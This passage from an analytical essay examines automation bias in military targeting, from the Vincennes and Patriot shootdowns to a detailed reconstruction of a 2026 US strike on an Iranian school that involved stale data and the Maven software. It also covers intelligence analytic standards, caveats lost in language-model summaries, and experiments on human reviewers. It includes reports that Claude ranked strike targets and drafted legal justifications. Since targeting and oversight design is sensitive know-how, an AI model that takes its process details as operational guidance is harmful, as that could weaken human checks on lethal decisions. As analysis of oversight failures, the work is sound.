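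Crowe argued that none of these errors was decisive. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If so, the default label mattered more than the misreadings, and better radar would not have saved the airliner. One reason to doubt Crowe's argument is that he was reviewing the conduct of his own forces and placed the main responsibility on Iran. Another is that the crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile shortly before the missiles were launched, according to the Iran Chamber Society. But the airliner was not heading for the Sides, so its crew had less to fear from being wrong.

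Crowe concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed". Ding considers that test too narrow, because software can contribute to an accident even when it works as its designers intended. Crowe's own recommendations support Ding's view. He wanted the large display to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and he wanted vital information to stand out so that the captain would not have to look elsewhere for it.

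### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues compare the two services because their systems offer similar choices. People can identify and engage targets manually, have the software recommend targets for a person to engage, or let it fire by itself unless a person intervenes.

The Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. On the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty.

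Kahn and colleagues rightly conclude that neither arrangement removes the risk of disaster, but the comparison can't show which is safer. It covers two shootdowns in one month and one shootdown 15 years earlier, but not how many aircraft each service tracked in similar danger. Patriot crews in 2003 were mainly defending against ballistic missiles, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle at sea.

The division between trusting people and trusting machines was also less clear than the comparison suggests. The same 1991 manual told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and it had not given the correct IFF reply. A person who applies that rule still makes the decision, but the rule already determines what to do when in doubt. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado used much the same reasoning.

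### What carries over to machine learning

Learned models have the same problem with rare targets. A model that searches a province for 100 launchers, like a Patriot battery among 41,000 friendly sorties, can produce many false alarms even if its error rate is low. Checks on a model's output may also fail to be independent, as in the Tornado case. An analyst who confirms a suspect by looking at the phone records that produced his score is only checking the same evidence again. Learned systems also need people who can recognise an unfamiliar failure.

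Finding the cause of a mistake is harder with a learned model. The British board could read Patriot's criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend tighter ones. A neural network has no comparable list of criteria. Investigators would need its training images, its labels and the exact version in use, and might still have to infer the cause from further tests. Retraining it could correct one error but introduce others. Hawley expected newer automation to share Patriot's difficulty with ambiguous cases. That comparison may underrate learned models, which can handle far more varied images than hand-written rules, although they can also give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions.

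The air defence cases also had unusually good evidence of who had been hit. The RAF knew that its Tornado was friendly and missing, and Iran Air had a passenger list. When a strike kills a man whom a model labelled a militant, there may be no record that could prove the label wrong, and those with the power to order an inquiry may not do so. Mistakes by targeting software could therefore be more common than mistakes by air defence crews and still lead to fewer official reports.

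Time pressure is the feature of air defence that applies least to reviewing targets. A radar crew that believes a missile is coming has to act within minutes or seconds, while an analyst reviewing a list of targets usually faces no such danger. Time pressure explains even less about a mistaken strike on a fixed site, such as the Iranian school hit in 2026, because planners can usually check a building days or months beforehand.

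## How did the Minab school stay on a target list?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but press investigations, a UN fact-finding mission and reportedly the Pentagon's early review attributed the strike to US forces. The most detailed account of how the school became a target is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries reporting by Bloomberg. Its main sources are unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who describe a series of small, preventable mistakes. Most of what the public knows about the planning depends on their accounts.

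Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school building and its grounds. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN mission concluded that the building was the intended target. It rejected the possibilities that a missile had gone astray or that the damage came from an attack on the military compound next door. The missiles therefore seem to have hit the building the planners chose, which they had mislabeled.

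Most counts of the dead come from Iranian authorities. The UN mission's report gives 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, a figure that Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* traces to the Minab prosecutor on 9 April. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) has a breakdown that adds up to the same total: 120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Other figures are higher. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "a reported 168" in a March statement released by OHCHR, his office. A letter from more than 70 US lawmakers, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), still used a reported 175 in October. Bloomberg's count is more than 150, including at least 123 children. The figure of 156 is the best documented, although no outside body seems to have verified it name by name. (Many reports call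 Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, but by ABC Color's count 73 of the 120 dead pupils were boys.)

### From naval compound to school

The old label was probably correct once. Years earlier, US intelligence had identified the site as a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, and the school stood on land that used to be inside that compound. The Corps' naval arm still had an installation less than 100 yards away. The dates below come from the Los Angeles Times, except Amnesty International's date for the wall, which Military Times reported.

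| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall appears between the school and the compound | Satellite images analysed by Amnesty |
| By 2017 | Builders seem to have finished the walls and separate entrances | Commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | A commercial satellite image |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst records changes at the site | Unnamed officials |
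| Before the strike | The site goes into Maven, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed officials |

The former officials who spoke to Albergotti called the changes in the satellite images subtle, while the officials in the Pentagon investigation said there was clear evidence of a new use. Both descriptions may be fair, because reviewers would have had to compare a photograph with an older one to notice that a wall was new, while play markings are easier to recognise. The school could also be identified without satellite images, since it had its own website and was active on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

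The age of the military's own images is harder to explain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a New York Times report that they were seven years old. In *US Democratic senators demand Pentagon release investigation into deadly Iran school strike*, Güldoğan (2026) writes that US senators cited reports that the planners' outdated images did not show a school. But images from about 2019 should have shown the walls and play markings that were visible in 2018. Either the images were older than reported, or they were too poor to show the markings, or someone looked at them without asking what the building was now used for, a problem that newer images would not have solved.

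### The analyst's note and the target database

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's headline describes this as a note "saying one was a school", but the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about modifications, so the analyst may not have realized what the building had become. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times after that but didn't update the database.

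That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence analysis agency, oversees both MIDB and its intended replacement, an automated system called MARS that is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The outdated record in Minab was therefore a known type of error, and officials had years of warning to expect more like it.

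MARS might have prevented the mistake, but only if someone had connected it to the tool that held the analyst's remarks. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the main one. If MARS had copied the old MIDB record, it would still have listed the school as a naval facility. Someone also had to be responsible for correcting the record based on an analyst's remarks, and no public account names a person or office with that job.

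CNN's sources, who are also unnamed, gave a more damaging account. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, they said that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential Iranian targets, for reasons of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iranian state media, also relays CNN's report and specifies that the warnings were in the databases. This account and the one about the lost note can both be true. Commanders may never have seen the remarks about Minab but still have known that many of their records were old. If so, they could have ordered a check without knowing what it would find.

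### Planning, vetting and approval

The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials in the investigation said this order shortened the time for finalising targets. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had put the Revolutionary Guard's navy high on its list, so the wrong label gave the school a high priority.

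US doctrine separates vetting, which checks whether the intelligence about a target is accurate, from validation, which checks whether attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Only vetting directly tests the label, and according to The Decoder it is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Albergotti's sources described another human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in which anyone who saw an anomaly would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images. They did not know whether anyone did so in this case.

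Target approval can involve analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. A lawyer who reads "Revolutionary Guard naval facility" can reasonably advise that the site is a lawful target, and a commander can reasonably decide that it is worth striking. Both would have been judging a facility that no longer existed. Adding reviewers helps little if they all rely on the same record. If four reviewers worked from separate evidence and each caught half of all wrong labels, only about 6% of wrong labels would get past all four. But if all four read the same record and nothing in it looked odd, they would approve every wrong label.

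The rush explains less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check of one target takes an analyst an hour. Then 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one 40-hour week. Under the rule described earlier, if bombing a school is as bad as wasting 10,000 hours of analysts' time, an analyst should check any target with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being a school. Counting only Minab, nearly one in 1,000 of the first day's targets was a school. Checking all of them would have been worth the time, and analysts could have started long before the final week on fixed sites that had been on US lists for years.

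A shortage of people may be part of the reason they did not. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who ran Project Maven, said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. But he saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Shanahan spoke on the record, unlike most of the people quoted about Minab, but the published accounts do not suggest that he took part in the investigation.

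### The missing civilian-harm review

A separate team might have examined the site without relying on its label. After a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm. They mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who was likely to be there and suggested less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several of them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and that Central Command's team went from 10 people to one. The lawmakers' October letter reports a similar cut at Central Command and a drop from more than 30 people to seven at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required the Pentagon to set up.

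No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, according to the officials in the investigation. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision not to involve the group in planning. Even a fully staffed team would not have helped if nobody had sent it the list. The review had become routine but was not mandatory.

It might not have saved the school, as Bloomberg acknowledges. A team that started from the label "naval facility" might have mapped the houses around the building and never checked the building itself. But its members would at least have been looking for civilians, and a school with more than 400 pupils, its own entrances and a website would have been fairly easy to find. One remaining staff member could not have searched for civilians at 1,000 targets in a few days.

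### What Maven did with the record

According to people involved in the investigation, the Minab site went into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, with its classification still uncorrected, and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target fitted the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes.

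None of these accounts suggests that Maven's computer vision examined the school and mistook it for a base. It is less clear which part of the software produced the recommendation. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times reported that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti's sources, however, said that people had compiled the list of fixed sites over decades. These reports are compatible if the software mostly selected and ranked sites from that list. In that case, a mislabelled school could be placed high even if the ranking worked perfectly.

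Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target, the officials said. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Displaying two records on one map is a different function from checking whether they agree or whether either is ten years old, but a user might assume Maven does both because it combines many sources of data.

This looks like an error of omission, although in the laboratory versions the computer missed an event that it was supposed to detect. If Maven had no function for finding stale records, the lack of a warning about Minab was no evidence that its record was current. Training staff to be more sceptical of Maven's recommendations might not have helped, because they misunderstood what the software did. A written list of the checks it did not perform could have corrected that misunderstanding.

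A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from the contract.

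After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible, but does not prove that Palantir had promised one before. The check may well be worth having, but the person did not say how many bad records it misses. Staff who trusted a check that apparently did not exist may also trust an imperfect one even more.

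### Human error, AI or both?

Albergotti's sources concluded in March that people were to blame. Six months later, the officials in the Pentagon investigation listed overreliance on AI among several causes, and Palantir denied that its software was at fault. All three could be partly right, because they were describing different stages. People assigned the label and failed to correct it. Central Command staff seem to have relied on the software to find such errors, which is probably what the officials meant by overreliance. Palantir may never have agreed to find them.

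The argument that AI would have avoided the mistake is weaker. Albergotti points out that a closer look at satellite images, or an internet search, could have revealed the school, and that software can take in far more information than people can. That is a good reason to use software to check old records, but Central Command reportedly used software to get through the list faster.

Each group also had limited information or a possible motive for its account. Albergotti's former officials spoke when the full investigation had only just begun. The investigation's officials had better access, but they may want to draw attention to Hegseth's staff cuts or to share the blame with a contractor. Palantir has an obvious commercial interest in its denial. A copy of what the staff saw on their screens would settle much of the dispute. If Maven displayed the date of the Minab record, the users are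 mainly responsible for not questioning it. If it showed a recommendation without indicating the record's age, the design contributed to the mistake, whatever the contract required.

The UN mission's findings complicate all three accounts. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, someone considered the site shortly before the strike, and the old classification is only part of the explanation. The intelligence could also have moved a site already on the list to the top.

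### The UN findings and the unreleased report

On 17 September the mission, a group of independent experts appointed under the UN Human Rights Council, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found no evidence of military use of the school. In its view, US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, which the law requires, and had acted recklessly because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

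Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, writes that the mission found the school building was intentionally targeted. The mission concluded that US forces aimed at that building and were reckless about whether it was civilian, which does not mean they knew it was full of children. The finding of recklessness depends on what the planners knew. CNN's report of ignored warnings would support it, but a note that never reached the planners would not.

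The finding is not legally binding. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. Reuters' *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that President Trump had already said "I don't think it was us" on 24 June.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, came closer than Trump to acknowledging the strike. He told a House committee in May that his staff had reviewed 39 reported incidents at schools and that only the one in Minab correlated with a US strike, according to Anadolu Agency's *US lawmakers press CENTCOM chief on deadly Iran school strike*. But he declined to accept responsibility while the investigation continued, and said the case was unusually complex because the school was near an active cruise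 missile base. The base could explain why US forces attacked the area, but not why they would aim at the school.

A few days earlier, Cooper had told the Senate that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions (Hernandez, 2026, *US military still probing deadly attack on Iranian girls' school*). That is a rate of about 0.007%, but it measures investigations rather than mistakes, and a wrong label on an empty warehouse might never lead to an investigation. The mission also attributed a deadly strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that day to the United States, which Central Command denies.

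The military could have used the investigation's findings to look for other bad records while the war continued. But CNN's sources said Central Command let only a few officers see the investigators' interviews, even though commanders still launching strikes might have needed the information. By early July nobody had ordered the broader intelligence review that the DIA normally carries out after an important strike. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undercut Trump's claims about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites.

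The investigators reportedly submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In October, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still under way. ABC Color reported on 27 November that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but that period would not begin as long as the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished.

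## What makes a human check of a model's output work?

Several people could have stopped the strike on the Minab school, but they seem to have relied on the same outdated record. A human check of a model's output is independent only if the reviewer has other evidence, enough time, the authority to reject the output and no penalty for doing so. The reviewer is often an intelligence analyst, who receives a match or a machine-written summary and must decide whether to put it in a report. US analysts worked under written rules for handling doubtful evidence long before these systems were introduced.

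### The analytic standards

In 2002 US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring standards for intelligence analysis. The current standards are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued to all US intelligence agencies. Officials usually call it ICD 203.

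Under the directive, an analyst must describe how good her sources and methods are, including how old the information is and whether someone may be trying to deceive her. She must separate what the sources report from what she assumes and what she concludes. She must also assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, identify signs that would change her judgement.

The directive sets a scale of words for likelihood. "Almost no chance" means 1% to 5%, "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%, "very likely" 80% to 95% and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. Confidence is separate and depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst can have high confidence that a tossed coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But it does not define the confidence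 levels, and according to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies use them inconsistently.

An analyst who wrote a report on the Minab site under these rules should have disclosed that the information was many years old. But an entry in a target database is not a report, and much intelligence never goes into a report. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments estimates that a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. He says the best work often reaches the customer by email or telephone. This is the impression of one practitioner who dislikes the scale, but it is a reason not to assume that daily practice follows a written standard.

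### Where a score or a summary fits badly

A score of 0.9 from the launcher model would be "very likely" on the directive's scale. But in the earlier province example, even a corrected score of 0.9 meant a probability of only about 0.8%, which is below the range for "almost no chance". An analyst who reads the score as a probability could therefore choose a term from the wrong end of the scale.

The word "confidence" also causes confusion because software often displays a model's score as "confidence: 90%". An analyst who writes "high confidence" because of that score is describing the model's output, but her reader will expect an opinion about the evidence.

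An analyst may not even know that a model was involved. McMahon (2024), a senior US intelligence analyst, points out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that agencies already use AI to process and organise the information that analysts later search. McMahon concludes that any statement about whether AI contributed to a finding would be "uncertain at best".

ODNI has since tried to make the use of AI easier to see. Federal News Network reports that in December 2024 it told agencies how to cite AI output, including output from classification models and generative AI, in work that uses public and commercial data. The earlier version of that standard had no citation rules for AI, according to Pangea Research. In January 2025, a broader directive on AI, ICD 505, required agencies to tell recipients when AI had produced or substantially influenced the data they received, unless secrecy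 or operations prevented it. Staff also had to be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings, and they remained accountable for their analysis. The Biden administration issued the directive three days before leaving office. The next administration amended it, and it is unclear whether the directive was still in force in late 2026. Either way, an analyst would learn very little from a notice that AI was involved unless it came with an error rate.

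Language models raise a different problem because they can replace an observation with a conclusion. McMahon imagines a surveillance team that watches a suspected spy drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the side of the road. A model might summarize this as "drove evasively". That may be right, but a lost or drunk driver could do the same things, and someone reading the summary cannot tell what the team saw.

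McMahon wants an AI tool to quote and cite the original reports, mark its own assumptions, and explain why the alternatives are weaker. The tool would also have to revise its findings if a later report established that someone else had been driving. These requirements are sensible, but a language model can write a plausible alternative on request without anyone having weighed it, in which case the tool's report would meet the requirement on alternatives in form only.

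### How a caveat disappears

The next table follows one invented match from the launcher model to a commander's briefing.

| Stage | What the next person reads | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Launcher, score 0.91, image 14 hours old | Flags with this score are rarely right in this province |
| Analyst's note | Long vehicle partly under a net. Roughly even chance that it is a launcher, but it could be a fuel tanker. Request another satellite pass. | The age of the image |
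| Language model's summary of 60 notes | An analyst identified a possible launcher near the village | The likelihood, the tanker and the request for another pass |
| Briefing | Launcher near the village, detected by AI and confirmed by an analyst | The word "possible", and the fact that the model and the analyst used the same image |

Nobody in the chain intended to mislead the commander. "Possible" is a fair short form of both "roughly even chance" and "one in fifty", so the person preparing the briefing cannot recover the original meaning. The final version also presents one image as two pieces of evidence. Intelligence agencies have a rule that might catch part of this. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires an analyst who substantially changes the description of an intelligence source to indicate the change and give a reason. The rule will not help if nobody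 treats the briefing slide as an analytic product.

People have also lost caveats like these when no AI was involved. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned landing at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. In 2002 the public version of the Iraq estimate left out qualifications such as "we judge" that were in the classified text. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded two years later that the omissions had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

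Language models may make such losses more common. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated the results more broadly than the texts did, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were almost five times as likely as human-written ones to contain a broad generalisation. Newer models may do better, and intelligence reports differ from research papers, so an agency should not assume that this figure applies to its own work. It could easily repeat the test on its own reports by counting how many of the original caveats remain in the summaries.

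The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, studied the last stage of the chain in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned. Its researchers worked for seven months with British assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other departments. They concluded that AI is valuable for analysts who combine many sources, and that failing to adopt it could weaken the authority of their assessments. But they also found that AI can add to the uncertainty already in intelligence. They recommended formal accreditation for AI systems used in analysis, training for the officials who read the results, and optional expert briefings just before decisions that depend heavily on these systems. The study is evidence of what practitioners want, but it did not measure whether ministers make better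 decisions after such a briefing.

A simpler safeguard would be to store the caveat separately from the prose. Briefing software could display the launcher only with the analyst's likelihood, the date of the image and the main alternative. The summary could then be shortened without losing the caveat.

### Other evidence, and freedom to refuse

Several reviews can miss the same error if they rely on the same data, as happened before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the embassy and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that his agency had meant to target a Yugoslav arms procurement office. An officer had used an unsuitable method to locate the office from its street address, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at a former address. Reviewers then checked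 the target against those same databases, a process that Tenet called circular. One intelligence officer doubted the location before the strike, but his warnings did not stop it. China rejected the explanation that the bombing was a mistake.

Reviewers who can see the raw data may still miss a model's errors if they already know its answer. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%, even though they could all see the X-rays.

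Reviewers may also have formal authority to refuse but be discouraged from using it. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a page of reasons, an analyst with a quota has a strong incentive to approve doubtful cases. Lavender's operators reportedly had about 20 seconds for each approval and superiors who shouted for more targets. A supervisor can check the records for this problem. If a random sample suggests that 5% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who has handled 500 should have seen about 25 bad ones. A reviewer who has refused none is probably not checking them or does not feel able to refuse.

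### Five hundred hours

Checking 1,000 recommendations for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours. If an analyst can do six hours of careful checking in a shift, 84 analysts could finish in a day. A targeting cell of 20 people, like the one in the exercises that CSIS cited, would need just over four days. To finish in one day, it would have to cut each check to about seven minutes.

If the software keeps proposing 1,000 targets a day, the cell can check 240 of them properly and the backlog grows by 760 a day. Commanders can hire more analysts, raise the threshold, leave some targets alone or shorten the check. Shortening the check is tempting because the number of approved targets stays the same, and the extra errors may not come to light for months, if ever.

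Checking targets takes far fewer analysts if it happens after targets are chosen for a strike. Manson reported that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day. Checking each for half an hour would take about 417 analysts on duty every day, or a staff of nearly 600 allowing for days off. But US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran, and checking only those would take 29 analysts on duty, or a staff of about 40. Having two people review each target separately would double the staff to about 80, still a small number for a force the size of Central Command.

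These figures are averages, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Some moving targets disappear in less than half an hour, and some sites take far longer to investigate. Still, a command can use a quick look to discard weak recommendations, then reserve the long check for targets it intends to attack.

### Three remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the machine's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to answer before the AI's suggestion appeared, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, though people still followed some wrong suggestions. Participants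 liked the most effective designs least, so an agency that chose software by user satisfaction might reject a more effective design.

In a less encouraging study, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first may make people more attached to their own answer rather than better at recognising a wrong one. That attachment would help if the software often makes dangerous mistakes that an expert can see, but not if the software is usually right and the expert is the weaker judge.

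In a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both omission and commission. In a 1998 experiment with 25 airline pilots, external accountability made no clear difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors. With so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. An agency that wants the students' result would have to hold reviewers accountable for accuracy, not just count the targets they approve.

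A third remedy is to let people experience the system's failures during training. Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) gave 24 participants a simulated industrial process and an automated aid that diagnosed its faults. Some received wrong diagnoses in training, while the others were only told that the aid could make mistakes. Afterwards, those who had seen the aid fail checked more of the information needed to verify its advice, though still not all of it. This supports Hawley's advice to give Patriot crews difficult cases instead of set drills. But the experiment was small, and practice with wrong diagnoses may not prepare people for a missing alert or an outdated record.

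These trials mostly try to change the reviewer. Kahn and colleagues argue that technical design and the organisation also contribute to automation bias. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* offers some evidence that design matters. In its simulations, people used an AI tool to sort security alerts, and the wording of the explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts influenced whether they relied on the tool too much or remained sceptical. An update to the display could therefore change how carefully analysts check a supplier's product, even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

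A model's quality also affects how well people check its output. McMahon cites research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI tool put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with a worse one. An agency that improves its model should therefore test its reviewers again.

### Rare targets and planted errors

The most practical remedy comes from airport security, where screeners have a similar problem. They look at thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in crowded images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

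The "99% accurate" launcher model would give analysts almost the same task, since only about one in a hundred of its flags across the province was correct. If analysts missed launchers as often as the volunteers missed tools, they would wrongly dismiss about 30 of the 99 that the model found. The check would lower recall from 99% to about 70%.

Some of the misses in the laboratory may have been hasty key presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, although later experiments with harder images found that it could persist. Trained staff show the effect too. In a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues, 125 newly trained US airport screeners detected more threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in twenty did. After a block of trials with many threats and immediate feedback, the screeners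 did better when threats became rare again. An imagery team could try a similar warm-up at the start of a shift.

Airports also plant test items during real work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and managers can measure how many each screener catches.

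The same method could test people who review targets. Where a system's recommendations are usually right, errors are the rare items, so supervisors would plant wrong recommendations, such as a clinic that the file still lists as a barracks. Suppose the 20-person cell checks 240 recommendations a day and receives five planted errors on top. If it catches 80 of the 100 planted errors over 20 working days, its catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If it also correctly rejects 80 of the system's own recommendations in that time, the system probably made about 100 errors, and the cell missed about 20 of them. Checking the planted items would take up only 2% of the cell's time, and the official who accepted the system's error rate would have a measured catch rate instead of an assumed one.

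The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Reviewers may learn to spot artificial errors, and supervisors cannot plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of. Planting a false target in a live system is also dangerous, so the software would have to withdraw it as soon as the reviewer decided and block any order to strike it until then. No military seems to have published results from a trial of this kind in targeting.

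### When a check does more harm than good

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that cannot pass bills, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, and none was a serving Pentagon official. Their concern fits the staffing figures and the laboratory evidence, but the hearing produced no measurement of how often rushed approvals go wrong. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials about possibly faulty AI-assisted operations (Briseño, 2026,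 *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

Kahn (2025), who argues the opposing case in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but adds that human intervention can make matters worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the correct angle, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, pilots should monitor the launch closely while trying to "remain out of the loop".

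Slower work by people can't be assumed to be reliable either. The errors in Belgrade and in the Iraq estimate did not involve machine learning, and the Minab label was out of date years before Maven used it. The Iraq estimate, however, was rushed and took about three weeks. As with Lavender, a fair comparison would need the human error rate, which armed forces rarely publish.

The cost rule from earlier can show when a check is worth having. Let e be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and d the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly rejects. With F and N again the costs of a false positive and a false negative, and ignoring her time, the check reduces the total cost when

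e × c × F > (1 − e) × d × N.

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of those but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. In every 100 recommendations, she removes three errors and adds almost five. The check is still worthwhile if a false positive does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a false negative, which most people would accept for a strike near civilians. It isn't worthwhile for the catapult launch, because the computer is almost never wrong there and even a few bad corrections would outweigh the good ones.

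Delay affects the calculation through N. A mobile launcher may drive away and fire while the analyst spends half an hour examining its image, so a slow check could lead to deaths. Delay matters much less for a fixed site.

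## Who answers for a wrong label or an accepted error?

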